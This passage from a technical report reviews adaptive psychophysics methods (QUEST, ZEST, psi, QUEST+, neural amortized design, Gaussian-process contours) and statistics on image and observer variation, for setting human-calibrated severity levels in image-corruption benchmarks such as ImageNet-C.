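The experimenter doesn't have to use the strength that QUEST suggests. The documentation of *jsQUEST*, a JavaScript version for online experiments, advises changing any suggestion outside the possible range and then updating the estimate with the strength actually shown. The same method works for JPEG compression, where the program may suggest a quality setting of 4.6 and the experimenter has to show 4 or 5.

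The estimate can still fall outside the range. Some contrast thresholds estimated in King-Smith's laboratory were above 100%, which is physically impossible for the patterns on the screen. A QUEST run on a mild corruption could likewise return a 50% threshold stronger than the software can produce. As with a fitted curve, such an estimate means only that the threshold lies beyond the strongest setting.

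### Where to put the next trial

The most probable threshold, or mode, is not always the best place for a trial. The prior in the table is skewed, with its mode at 0.20 and its mean (on the log scale) at 0.27. King-Smith and colleagues had a much more skewed prior, fitted to 18,944 contrast thresholds from their laboratory. It fell steeply towards low thresholds and slowly towards high ones, because some patients see very poorly. A trial at its mode is close to the steep edge. If the observer says "no", the multiplication removes only the small amount of probability below the edge, and the next trial is at nearly the same level.

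They compared the options by going through every possible sequence of answers in runs of up to 20 trials and weighting each by its probability, so their figures contain no simulation noise. These are the errors after eight yes/no trials:

| Next trial at | Final estimate | Typical error (log10 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 0.110 |
| Median | Mean | 0.114 |
| Mode | Mean | 0.152 |
| Mode | Peak after dividing out the prior (original QUEST) | 0.248 |

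They gave the name ZEST (Zippy Estimation by Sequential Testing) to the version that uses the mean. Its advantage was larger in two-alternative forced choice, where 11 trials at the mean gave a more accurate threshold than 20 at the mode. Part of this advantage must come from the skewed prior, since a Gaussian's mode and mean are equal. But King-Smith and colleagues also cite 1986 simulations by Emerson in which the mean did better than the mode in a forced-choice task, even with no prior information about thresholds.

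*jsQUEST* also offers a quantile of the distribution, which can lie off-centre. With the default settings, the first trial is 2.24 times as intense as the experimenter's guess at the threshold. An offset towards easier trials makes sense in a two-way task, where lucky guesses make difficult trials uninformative. King-Smith and colleagues calculate that the most informative fixed strength in such a task gives 90% correct answers. For the invented 16-way observer, the most informative strength is almost the same as the midpoint, so the mean is adequate for placing trials.

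The yes/no results are generally the better guide to the 16-way task. King-Smith and colleagues assumed that observers say "yes" on 3% of blank trials, which is close to the 6% chance of guessing correctly among 16 categories and far from the 50% chance with two. After 20 well-chosen trials, the yes/no runs had gained 65% of the information that 20 trials at the ideal strength would give, compared with 14% for the two-way runs.

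These results all come from simulated observers who fit the assumptions exactly. According to the same paper, Shelton and colleagues found in 1982 that a staircase, PEST and a maximum-likelihood method similar to QUEST were about equally efficient with real observers. In the comparison of fixed-step and Bayesian staircases described earlier, the advantage of the Bayesian procedures in simulations also did not appear in people.

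### What the prior does to an average

ZEST keeps the prior in the final estimate, whereas the original QUEST divides it out. The better choice depends on how the threshold will be used.

King-Smith and colleagues distinguish interpretation bias from measurement bias. Interpretation bias concerns how a clinic infers a patient's real threshold from a single estimate. ZEST avoids it if the prior describes the clinic's patients correctly, because the estimate is then right on average over all the patients who could have produced the same answers. Measurement bias is the difference between a patient's real threshold and the average estimate from many runs on that patient. ZEST usually has this bias because each run pulls the estimate towards the centre of the prior. In their three-trial example, an observer with an unusually high log threshold of 4.0 gets an average estimate of 3.3.

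A benchmark designer is closer to the second situation, with many people but one corruption, whose threshold may be far from what the designer expected. As a rough example, suppose the prior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 log10 units, and the real threshold is at twice the expected noise SD. With 15 trials per person and the standard error of 0.135 from the staircase example, the average estimate would be about 15% too low. With 40 well-placed trials per person, it would be about 6% too low. Testing more people doesn't reduce this bias, because the prior shifts the estimate from every run by the same amount in the same direction.

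The remedy is to use the prior to choose the strengths but leave it out of the final threshold estimate, either by dividing the posterior by the prior or by fitting a psychometric function to all the recorded answers. Dividing out the prior makes estimates from single short runs much noisier, as the last row of the table shows, but averaging over observers reduces this noise, while it would not reduce the bias from the prior.

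Centering a broad prior on the wrong threshold does little harm to the search itself. King-Smith and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.745 log units. When they moved the true thresholds a full log unit away from its center, the search needed less than one extra trial. With a narrow prior that wrongly assumed the threshold was known to within 20%, the search would need many more trials to recover.

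### A slope from contrast detection

The fixed slope is a more serious problem for photographs. Researchers know the value of 3.5 from experiments in which people detect faint patterns, and detection goes from chance to near certainty over a small range of contrast. To compare it with the spreads used so far, one can match the standard deviations of the two curves. On a log10 axis that of the Weibull is

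$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{6}\,\beta \ln 10} = \frac{0.557}{\beta}$$

so $\beta = 3.5$ corresponds to a spread of 0.16. The invented observer has a spread of 0.335, or a $\beta$ of about 1.7.

Real data suggest that the invented figure is, if anything, too small. A cumulative Gaussian through the human scores of Geirhos and colleagues at noise widths of 0.1 and 0.35, with the noise-free score as its ceiling, has a spread of 0.39, which gives a $\beta$ of 1.4. The estimate is fragile because it rests on two points, but shifting the ceiling by 1.5 percentage points either way keeps the spread between 0.36 and 0.42. The curve is this shallow partly because it averages over easy and hard photographs.

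King-Smith and colleagues tested almost exactly this mismatch by simulating observers with a slope of 1.75 while the program assumed 3.5. The threshold estimates were only slightly worse. After 20 trials, the error was about what 17 trials would have given with the correct slope, and after eight trials the average bias was only 0.015 log units. But the program's stated uncertainty was too low. After eight trials it gave a standard deviation of 0.116 log units, while the actual error was 0.164.

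The discrepancy should grow as the trials accumulate and the prior matters less. With 40 trials near the midpoint and an assumed spread of 0.16, the program would report a standard error of about 0.036 for the invented observer, whereas the calculation for constant stimuli gave 0.075 for 40 well-placed trials. If the experimenter stops when the reported error reaches 0.05, the run ends after about 20 trials, although about 90 are needed to reach that precision.

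Assuming too steep a slope also makes long runs less efficient. Near the threshold, the QUEST estimate moves almost exactly as in the Robbins–Monro staircase, with the assumed slope setting the size of the steps. If the assumed slope is twice the true one, the steps are half the size they would be with the correct slope. The loss is still mild at 20 trials, where three are wasted, but it grows in longer runs. In Levitt's figures, steps that are too small reduce efficiency much more than steps that are too large, so an experimenter who doesn't know the slope should assume a shallow one. This also makes the reported uncertainty too large instead of too small.

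The default lapse rate needs changing for the same reason. *jsQUEST* assumes a lapse rate of 1%, a guess rate of 50% and a threshold at 82% correct. If an observer clicks the wrong category by mistake at a noise SD of 0.08, the odds that the midpoint is at 0.08 rather than 0.32 rise by a factor of 47 with the default slope and lapse rate and the guess rate corrected to 1/16. With the invented observer's real curve, they rise by a factor of 6.

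As with constant stimuli, a wrong assumed slope has little effect on the threshold at the accuracy where the trials concentrate, but it biases thresholds that the experimenter reads off the assumed curve at other accuracies. With an assumed spread of 0.16, a run aimed at 71% correct would still approach the right SD of 0.20, but it would put the 50% threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.32. A designer who wants thresholds at several accuracies therefore needs a separate QUEST run for each, or a procedure that measures the slope.

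Even in contrast and colour tests, where 3.5 was a sensible choice, the stated uncertainty was somewhat too small. King-Smith and colleagues had 967 pairs of repeated colour thresholds from real people, with each threshold measured in an eight-trial ZEST run. The differences within pairs implied a standard deviation of 0.112 log units for a single threshold, 14% above the calculated 0.098. The excess was clearest at high thresholds, and King-Smith and colleagues suspect that people with severely impaired vision have shallower curves or thresholds that fluctuate from trial to trial.

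### Learning the slope as well

A program can estimate the slope as well as the threshold by giving every combination of the two a probability. Step 3 stays the same, but step 2 needs a new rule, because the most probable combination does not determine which strength would be most useful to test.

King-Smith and colleagues had already tried such a rule for the threshold alone. Their program calculates how uncertain the threshold would be after a correct answer and after a wrong one at each available strength, then picks the strength with the lowest expected variance. This took about 18 yes/no trials, compared with 20 for ZEST. Planning two trials ahead instead of one saved at most 0.4 trials in 16.

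The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, applies the same idea to threshold and slope together. Variance doesn't suit two quantities in different units, so they used entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability over the possibilities:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

Entropy is zero when one combination is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, set out the calculation for each candidate strength:

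1. Find the overall probability of a correct answer by averaging over all combinations of threshold and slope, weighted by their current probabilities.
2. Update the distribution as if the answer had been correct, then as if it had been wrong, and compute the entropy of both.
3. Average the two entropies, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers.

The next strength to test is the one with the lowest average. Barthelmé and Mamassian also give a shortcut that avoids the updates. Let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the entropy of a single answer that is correct with probability $p$. The expected drop in entropy is $h$ of the average accuracy minus the average of $h$ over the combinations. A strength is therefore worth testing if the answer is hard to predict now but would be easier to predict if we knew the curve.

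Suppose the experimenter knows that the invented observer's midpoint is 0.32 and thinks the spread is equally likely to be 0.335 or 0.16, the value for contrast detection. The uncertainty is then one bit.

| Noise SD of the next trial | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the spread is 0.335 | 85% | 71% | 51% | 31% |
| Accuracy if the spread is 0.16 | 94% | 86% | 51% | 16% |
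| Expected drop in entropy (bits) | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.023 |

A trial at the midpoint is useless here because both curves predict the same accuracy there. The psi method would place the trial at 0.20, where a single answer removes only about 2% of the uncertainty. If the slope were known and the midpoint were either 0.20 or 0.50, one trial at 0.32 would remove 12%. A procedure that estimates both midpoint and slope will therefore place trials on either side of the midpoint, and will estimate the midpoint accurately long before the slope.

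Barthelmé and Mamassian describe a variant for experimenters who don't need the slope. It minimises uncertainty about one threshold at a stated accuracy, while still allowing for an unknown slope and lapse rate. They also show that the method reduces to psi when it targets two such thresholds. A designer should therefore prefer the variant for a single severity level and psi for several.

Unknown lapse rates cause a similar conflict. If the lapse rate is one more quantity to estimate, the program may use trials on very easy images merely to measure it. To address this, Prins introduced the psi-marginal method in 2013, which sums the probabilities over all possible lapse rates before computing the entropy. It therefore chooses an easy trial only when a better estimate of the lapse rate would sharpen the estimate of the threshold or slope. In a corruption experiment, the clean photographs already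 provide much of the information about the lapse rate.

QUEST+, which Watson published in 2017, extends the entropy rule to any number of curve parameters, to stimuli with more than one dimension and to tasks with more than two possible responses. Each addition multiplies the size of the grid used in the computation. Twenty values for each of four parameters make 160,000 combinations, and the program has to go through them all for every candidate stimulus.

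The psi method and QUEST+ look convincing in simulation, but results with people are again weaker. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations in visual discrimination tasks* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) compared QUEST+ with constant stimuli and a simple staircase in 72 adults, who judged size, orientation or timing. The midpoints agreed, but the curves from 64 trials of QUEST+ were too steep, so people appeared more sensitive to small differences than they did with constant stimuli. If the same happened with corruptions, QUEST+ would place the 50% level correctly but put the milder and harsher levels too close to it. A designer could guard against this by running constant stimuli for one or two corruption types and comparing the slopes.

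### Networks trained on simulated observers

Recent work replaces the calculation between trials with a neural network. Researchers train the network to choose stimuli for many simulated observers, rewarding it for every rise in the probability it gives to the observer's true parameters. Training takes hours, but afterwards the network needs only one quick pass to update its estimates and choose the next stimulus. Researchers call this amortized design because one long computation serves all later experiments. Since the reward covers the whole run, the network can also learn to plan more than one trial ahead.

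*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a network, also called ALINE, on simulated 30-trial experiments with four unknowns: threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. The user can choose which of these the network targets. With threshold and slope as the targets, ALINE was about as accurate as QUEST+ and psi-marginal. With guess and lapse rates as the targets, QUEST+ did clearly worse than the other two, because it chose stimuli to estimate all four parameters, and threshold and slope, which are easier to learn, dominated that choice. ALINE instead chose stimuli at the extremes, where a mistake is more likely to come from a lapse or a guess.

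This weakness of QUEST+ hardly affects a corruption benchmark, where the guess rate is known and the lapse rate is estimated only to help estimate the threshold. The test conditions were also unusual, with lapse rates of up to 50% and guess rates from 10% to 90%. In the paper's printed formula, the probability of a positive response far below threshold is the guess rate *times* the lapse rate. Under this formula, an observer who never lapses would also never guess, so no procedure could learn the guess rate from the answers.

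ALINE took 0.002 seconds to propose a stimulus, compared with 0.02 for psi-marginal and 0.07 for QUEST+. The gain in speed is of little use here, because a person choosing among 16 buttons after seeing a photograph will not notice it. It would matter with more parameters, since the grids used by the older methods grow quickly as parameters are added.

ALINE works only with the priors it was trained on. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this restriction with IMBUE, a network that can also take in a new prior or the answers of earlier participants. A filter checks each earlier participant against the current participant's answers so far and leaves out any who don't seem to match.

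The comparison used 500 simulated experiments of 30 trials each. Without earlier data, IMBUE performed about as well as ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal. With data from five similar participants, it estimated threshold and slope with less error than the other methods from the second trial on, though the gap narrowed towards the end. With data from five unrelated participants, its error stayed close to that of the other methods. Adding the earlier participants' answers to ALINE's own record did not improve its estimates even when the participants were similar, and made them worse when they were not.

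The comparison favours IMBUE in that QUEST+ and psi-marginal received no earlier data, although both accept a prior and an experimenter could have built one from the same five participants. The experiment therefore shows that data from earlier participants are useful, but not whether using them requires a neural network. The "similar" condition also favoured IMBUE, because the earlier participants' thresholds differed from the current participant's by a standard deviation of only a tenth of the possible range. The filter lets experimenters use earlier data without knowing in advance who is similar, but Zhao and colleagues say it is less reliable in the first few trials, when earlier data help most. In another of their tasks, about preferences between baskets of goods, unrelated participants had an average reliability score of 0.48 after two trials, just under the cut-off of 0.5, and 0.25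 by the tenth.

Neither network is ready for use with photographs. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on lapse rates of at most 6%, but observers in the study by Geirhos and colleagues made more errors than that even on clean images. The network would need retraining on simulated observers with shallower curves and lower ceilings, and nobody has reported a test with real people.

### Contours for corruptions with two parameters

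Every procedure so far assumes a curve of known form along one axis. With two parameters, the threshold becomes a contour, a line through all the settings at which people get, say, half the answers right. One could run QUEST at several values of the first parameter and join up the results, but each run would start without using data from the others.

Gaussian-process methods avoid the waste. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole surfaces, and its main assumption is that nearby settings have similar values. The model sets accuracy to $g + (1-g-l)\,\Phi(f)$, where $f(a,b)$ is an unknown surface over two corruption parameters. This surface replaces $(x-m)/s$ in the psychometric function and can take any smooth shape. After each answer, the program revises its estimate of $f$, most strongly near the tested setting, and reports a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$ for every setting.

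The next trial should help to locate the contour. Uncertainty sampling, which Huang and colleagues use as a baseline in other tasks, picks the setting with the largest $\tau$. That would waste trials on images that are obviously easy or hopeless. Level-set estimation looks for the contour itself, and a common rule, called the straddle, picks the setting with the highest value of

$$1.96\,\tau - |\mu - f_c|$$

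where $f_c$ is the height of the contour, close to 0 for 50% correct in the 16-way task. Take three settings. The first has $\mu = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, so it is near the contour and already well known, and scores 0.29. The second has $\mu = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.6$ and scores 0.38. The third has $\mu = 2$ and $\tau = 0.8$, and although it is the most uncertain, it scores −0.43 because it almost certainly lies on the easy side. The program tests the second.

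AEPsych, an open-source package that Owen and colleagues released at Facebook in 2021, makes such methods usable by experimenters. It can also require accuracy to change in only one direction along a chosen parameter, which suits most corruptions. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) introduced rules that choose each setting by how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty over the whole surface. In benchmark problems and a model of contrast sensitivity with many stimulus dimensions, these rules located the contour more accurately than rules like the straddle, which score each setting on its own.

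Motion blur in ImageNet-C has two parameters, a radius (10, 15, 15, 15 and 20 over the five levels) and a sigma (3, 5, 8, 12 and 15). The code smears each point into a streak that fades like one half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of sigma pixels, and cuts the streak off after 2 × radius + 1 pixels. The cut removes the most at level 4, where it comes after 31 pixels, or 2.6 sigmas, and removes about 1% of the streak. The radius therefore has almost no effect on these images, and the contours in this region should run nearly parallel to the radius axis.

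The contours would have to bend at larger values of sigma. With the radius at 15, raising sigma beyond 30 or so barely changes the picture, because the streak is already almost even along its 31 pixels. If people still recognise more than half the objects there, the 50% contour never reaches a radius of 15, and a designer who had fixed the radius at that value would search for a threshold that does not exist. A contour map would reveal this from a single experiment. For motion blur, though, checking the code and fixing a large radius would work as well, and would leave QUEST+ with only one parameter to vary.

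Fog is a better candidate. One of its parameters sets the thickness and the other sets the amount of fine detail, and it isn't obvious how the two trade off for a person looking for a dog. With contours at 75, 50 and 25% correct, the designer could choose any path across the map, such as one that keeps the fog looking natural, and set a level wherever the path meets a contour.

The map takes more trials than a curve because the program has to estimate a shape that QUEST assumes. Mapping snow, which has seven parameters, is probably infeasible unless most of them matter as little as the radius of motion blur.

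## Variation between images and between observers

QUEST and the other procedures treat every answer as coming from one fixed curve. That is reasonable for a faint pattern that the experimenter can show hundreds of times. But some photographs remain recognisable under much heavier noise than others, and no observer can usefully judge the same photograph twice. Observers also differ, so one observer's threshold may not hold for another.

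### A photograph works only once

Reusing photographs would make the measured threshold too high, because observers remember what they have already recognised. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *LAION-C*, a benchmark with six artificial distortions such as mosaic tiles and pasted-on stickers, by giving each of 19 participants a separate set of 600 images. However, each image then has only one human answer, which isn't enough to tell whether a mistake came from a hard photograph or a weak observer.

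Rotating the photographs avoids this. In the running example, the experimenter could divide the 280 photographs into seven sets of 40 and the observers into seven groups. Each group sees every set once, but each set's noise strength differs from group to group. No observer sees a photograph twice, yet the experimenter gets answers for every photograph at all seven strengths, including the clean version. Because every strength is tested on the same photographs, none can end up with harder ones by chance.

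### A shallow curve made of steep ones

With a new photograph on every trial, the measured curve is an average over many curves, one for each photograph. Let photograph $i$ have its own midpoint $m_i$ and let all photographs share a within-image spread $s_w$, so that

$$F_i(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - m_i}{s_w}\right)$$

This is the probability that $m_i + s_w Z$ is at most $x$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Now draw the photograph at random, and suppose that the midpoints follow a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s_b$. The sum $m_i + s_w Z$ is then also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The average curve is therefore

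$$F(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - m}{\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

With a spread of 0.15 within images and 0.30 between them, the pooled spread is $\sqrt{0.0225 + 0.09} = 0.335$, the same as the invented observer's. That observer's gentle slope could therefore come mostly from the mixture of images. Like the observer's other values, the 0.15 is invented, but it is close to the 0.16 that QUEST's default slope implies for contrast detection, where the pattern stays the same from trial to trial.

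Mixing photographs of unequal difficulty increases the number of trials needed to measure a threshold. The information per trial is proportional to $1/s^2$, so for equal precision the pooled curve needs $(0.335/0.15)^2 = 5$ times as many trials as a set of equally hard photographs would. With equally hard photographs, the standard error of 0.075 that took 40 well-placed trials in the earlier example would take eight.

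It also changes what "50% correct" means. The next table shows how often the invented observer would recognise individual photographs at each strength, ignoring guesses and lapses.

| Noise SD | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs recognised more than 90% of the time | 76% | 51% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| Photographs in between | 22% | 39% | 48% | 39% | 22% |
| Photographs recognised less than 10% of the time | 2% | 10% | 26% | 51% | 76% |

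At the pooled midpoint, an SD of 0.32, about 26% of the photographs are almost impossible and another 26% are easy. The pooled curve can't show this variation, because it would be the same if every photograph had the same midpoint and a spread of 0.335.

To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to show some photographs to more than one person. If all photographs were equally hard, two observers with the same eyesight would both be right on 26% of trials at the midpoint. With the mixture of easy and hard photographs, they would both be right on 37%, because they would tend to be right on the same ones.

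This affects error consistency, a measure Li and colleagues use to compare people with networks. It is 0 if two observers agree on which images they get right only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they get exactly the same images right. The networks reached at most about 0.45 with the human answers, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that networks still behave very differently from people. But two equally good observers from the running example would reach only 0.47 at the midpoint, because chance decides many of the answers in the middle row of the table. Combining easy and hard levels would raise the figure. Li and colleagues had only one human answer per image, so they couldn't measure how well two people agree, and it isn't clear how far the networks fall short of human agreement.

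The number of photographs also limits precision. If 20 such observers all judge the same 40 photographs at the midpoint, their 800 answers give a standard error of 0.053 log10 units, and an unlimited number of observers would reduce it only to 0.051. Collecting 800 answers on 800 different photographs would reduce it to 0.017. The limit doesn't apply if the benchmark will contain only those 40 photographs, but most designers want a level that also suits untested photographs.

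### One strength for every photograph, or one for each

ImageNet-C adds noise of the same SD to every photograph at a given severity level. If the designer sets that level at the pooled midpoint, two classifiers can both score 51% even though one fails on the photographs that people can't recognise either and the other fails on many that people find easy. Setting the noise for each photograph at that photograph's human threshold would avoid this ambiguity.

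Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, measured similar thresholds with cropping and blurring instead of noise. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, they cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object. The smallest version that people still recognised is a threshold for that one photograph.

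They also found that the share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 71 percentage points between the smallest recognisable version and the next one down. If this fall is centred on 50%, it runs from about 85% to 15%, so a single step covers roughly two within-image spreads. This supports the idea that the curves for individual images are steep even though the average curve is shallow. On the same crops, the recognition rates of computer vision algorithms fell by only 14 points.

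However, the comparison favours a large human drop, because Ullman and colleagues chose the crops at the point where human recognition fell below 50%. An algorithm could have an equally steep drop at a different crop size, and these crops would miss it. A benchmark that used a human threshold for each photograph would have the same bias. People would score near the criterion on every image by design, while some images would be trivial for a network and others impossible. So the designer could compare average accuracy, but couldn't conclude from such a test that networks have shallower curves than people.

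*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) measured noise thresholds for 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. It described each image by its signal share, which is 0 for pure noise and 1 for the clean photograph. In each trial, a photograph emerged from noise as its signal share rose by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds. The observer pressed a key when ready and then named the category. Earlier correct answers earned more money.

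This procedure gets a threshold from one viewing, and memory has little effect because every earlier glimpse was noisier than the final one. But the threshold depends on the observer's caution, which forced choice is meant to prevent. A cautious person waits longer, and taking 0.8 seconds to press the key adds 0.05 to the signal share. The 20 observers were right 90.3% of the time, and Jang and colleagues used only correct answers to calculate the thresholds. The thresholds therefore mark when people felt ready to answer and were usually right, which is at a milder level of corruption than a 50% criterion would give.

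Caution and slow reactions shift all of a person's thresholds in much the same way, so they affect the ranking of the photographs much less. When Jang and colleagues split the observers into random halves and compared the average thresholds for each photograph, the correlation was 0.94. One can use this figure to check the invented spreads. If photographs differ by a standard deviation of $s_b$, and a single person's threshold for a photograph scatters around its average by $s_e$, then halves of ten people should correlate at

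$$r = \frac{s_b^2}{s_b^2 + s_e^2/10}$$

Setting $r = 0.94$ gives $s_e = 0.80\,s_b$, so photographs differed 1.25 times as much as one person's results for a single photograph, compared with 2 times in the running example. With a ratio of 1.25 and the same total of 0.335, the spread would be 0.21 within images and 0.26 between them. The mixture would then multiply the number of trials by 2.6 instead of 5, and 15% of the photographs would be nearly hopeless at the midpoint instead of 26%. The comparison is loose because $s_e$ includes differences in reaction time and the signal share isn't on a log scale. But it suggests that the image mixture has a large effect in real data and that the running example may exaggerate it.

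Measuring a threshold for each image with ordinary forced-choice trials requires many people. If observers' thresholds differ with a standard deviation of 0.10 log10 units, the spread across people for a single photograph is $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.18$. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 then takes about 26 well-placed answers, each from a different person. The 50,000 photographs in ImageNet-C would require 1.3 million answers.

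Jang and colleagues compared human thresholds with those of VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014. The correlation was 0.24 for an ordinary version and 0.53 for one they had trained on noisy images, so the better version explains 28% of the variance between photographs. If a designer used its predictions instead of human measurements to adjust the noise for each photograph, the variation between images would shrink only from 0.30 to about 0.25. The benchmark would also give an advantage to networks that resemble the one used to set its levels.

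A benchmark designer can keep one corruption strength per level and collect several human answers for a sample of the photographs, which is more practical than measuring 50,000 thresholds. The designer can then report a classifier's accuracy separately on the photographs that most people recognised. If the classifier fails on one of these, missing information is unlikely to be the cause.

### Combining the answers of several observers

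The simplest way to combine observers is to pool all their answers and fit one curve. If observers' midpoints differ by a standard deviation $s_o$ of 0.10, pooling increases the spread from 0.335 to $\sqrt{0.335^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.350$, or by 4%, and doesn't move the midpoint. Pooling hardly distorts the curve here because the differences between photographs are much larger than those between observers. With a single photograph, or a set of equally hard ones, the same observers would increase the spread from 0.15 to 0.18, or by 20%.

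Pooling does more harm to the error bar. With 20 observers and 40 trials each, the binomial formula treats the data as 800 independent answers and gives a standard error of 0.017. But the 40 answers from one person all depend on that person's eyesight, and 20 people are a small sample of the population. The correct standard error is 0.028. An experimenter can still pool the data and get a realistic interval by bootstrapping whole observers instead of single answers.

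A second method is to fit a curve for each person and average the midpoints on the log scale. The scatter among the individual estimates includes both real differences and measurement error, so dividing its standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$ gives a standard error for $N$ observers that accounts for both. Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level*, object that this method discards information. The averaging step ignores how precise each individual estimate is, so a person with 10 trials gets the same weight as a person with 100.

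They recommend a mixed model, which fits everybody at once. It estimates the average curve together with the amount by which people vary around it, and gains no extra parameters when more people take part. For a corruption experiment, the model could include the photographs as well:

$$P(\text{correct}) = g + (1-g-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x - m - a_i - b_j}{s_w}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the offset of photograph $i$ and $b_j$ is the offset of observer $j$. The software models the photograph offsets as draws from one Gaussian with mean 0 and the observer offsets as draws from another. It estimates their standard deviations, $s_b$ and $s_o$, rather than fitting each offset as a separate unknown. This only works if several people have judged the same photographs, as in the rotating design above, because $a_i$ can't be separated from the within-image spread when each photograph has only one answer.

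Moscatelli and colleagues covered only yes/no tasks, in which the curve runs from 0 to 100%, but they cite earlier studies that added guesses and lapses to such models. They compared their mixed model with separate fits for each person in 1,000 simulated experiments, each with eight observers who gave 360 answers each. Both methods estimated the midpoint almost perfectly, and each method's 95% interval missed the true value in 49 of the 1,000 experiments. The mixed model was better at detecting a difference in slope between two conditions. It detected one moderate difference 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the separate fits.

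Moscatelli and colleagues shifted all eight observers to the same midpoint before the simulation, so the observers differed only in slope. The midpoint result therefore doesn't show how the methods compare when midpoints vary, which is the case a benchmark designer faces. If every observer completes the same number of trials, though, there is little reason to expect the methods' averages to differ much.

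Individual curves are still worth plotting, as one of Moscatelli and colleagues' real data sets shows. In an experiment on judging how long a moving target was visible, a model that let slopes vary between people fitted far better than one that didn't, by 61 points on a standard scale that penalises extra parameters. When they removed one of the seven observers, the gap shrank to 5, so nearly all the evidence for differences in slope had come from that person.

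### More people or more trials

The same reasoning tells a designer how to divide up a fixed number of trials. If $N$ people do $n$ trials each, and each trial carries information $I$, the average midpoint has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(s_o^2 + \frac{1}{nI}\right)}$$

More trials shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more people shrink both. With $s_o = 0.10$ and the invented observer's 4.47 for $I$, the results are:

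| Observers | Trials each | Total trials | Standard error (log10 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 0.020 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.020 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.022 |

Doubling the trials per person lowers the standard error from 0.028 to 0.025, and doubling the number of people lowers it to 0.020. Eighty people with ten trials each give the same standard error as 40 people with 40 each, with half the total trials. But every new person needs instructions and practice, and ten trials are too few to show whether somebody is careless. The table also assumes that all trials are near the midpoint and that no two people see the same photograph.

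Short sessions become more useful if the procedure uses data from earlier participants. *A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (Kim, Pitt and colleagues, 2014) combines a mixed model with a procedure that, like the psi method, chooses stimuli by expected information. After each session, the program updates its estimate of how people vary and uses it as the prior for the next person.

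One study simulated contrast sensitivity tests using real measurements from 147 eyes, 67 of which had amblyopia ("lazy eye"). For each simulated person, the program could use the data from the other 146. To gain as much information as 200 trials with random stimuli and no earlier data, it needed 43 trials when it combined adaptive stimulus choice with earlier data, 62 with adaptive choice alone, and 152 with earlier data alone. To identify 90% of the amblyopic eyes, it needed 30 trials with earlier data and 53 without. Data from only four earlier people gave slightly smaller errors than the usual broad prior, and data from ten or 40 reduced the errors further.

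These gains apply to the estimate for one new person, as in a clinic. In the running example, knowing the group's average and its standard deviation of 0.10 provides as much information as about 22 trials on each new observer, since $1/(0.10^2 \times 4.47) = 22$. It does not improve the estimate of the group's average, because the information came from the group. A benchmark designer would benefit mainly from better placement of the first few trials. Kim and colleagues also describe a version that picks each stimulus to learn about the population, which is closer to the designer's aim, but they did not test it.

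### How much people differ

The advice to recruit more people depends on $s_o$, and the evidence about its size is mixed. Subramanian and colleagues note that online studies usually recruit more than 100 participants, but they consider their 14 sufficient because individual differences were very small. They may have hidden some differences by excluding anyone who scored below 50% on images without noise and by doubling the noise strength at each step. With steps that large, two people whose thresholds differ by a factor of 1.9 could receive the same value, even though a factor of two is three standard deviations of observer variation in the running example.

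Li and colleagues found larger differences, even though all their participants were students with normal or corrected vision who worked in a dark cabin with a chin rest. The human scores below are percentages averaged over the five levels of each distortion. This report adds the last row.

| Distortion | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance checkerboard | Geometric shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
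| Best observer | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average observer | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Gap | 7.2 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Some gap is inevitable because scores vary by chance. Each participant saw two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each one. Each person did 300 trials per distortion, so chance alone gives their score a standard deviation of 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The best of six equally able people will on average score 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The last row is calculated from these figures.

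The real gaps are 1.8 to 3.2 times as large. The smallest gap, for geometric shapes, would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, and the others less often. This calculation slightly overstates the role of chance, because everyone saw the same mix of easy and hard levels. Sampling error therefore doesn't explain the gaps. If abilities follow a Gaussian, the true standard deviation between observers averages about 6 points, ranging from 4 for geometric shapes to 9 for vertical lines.

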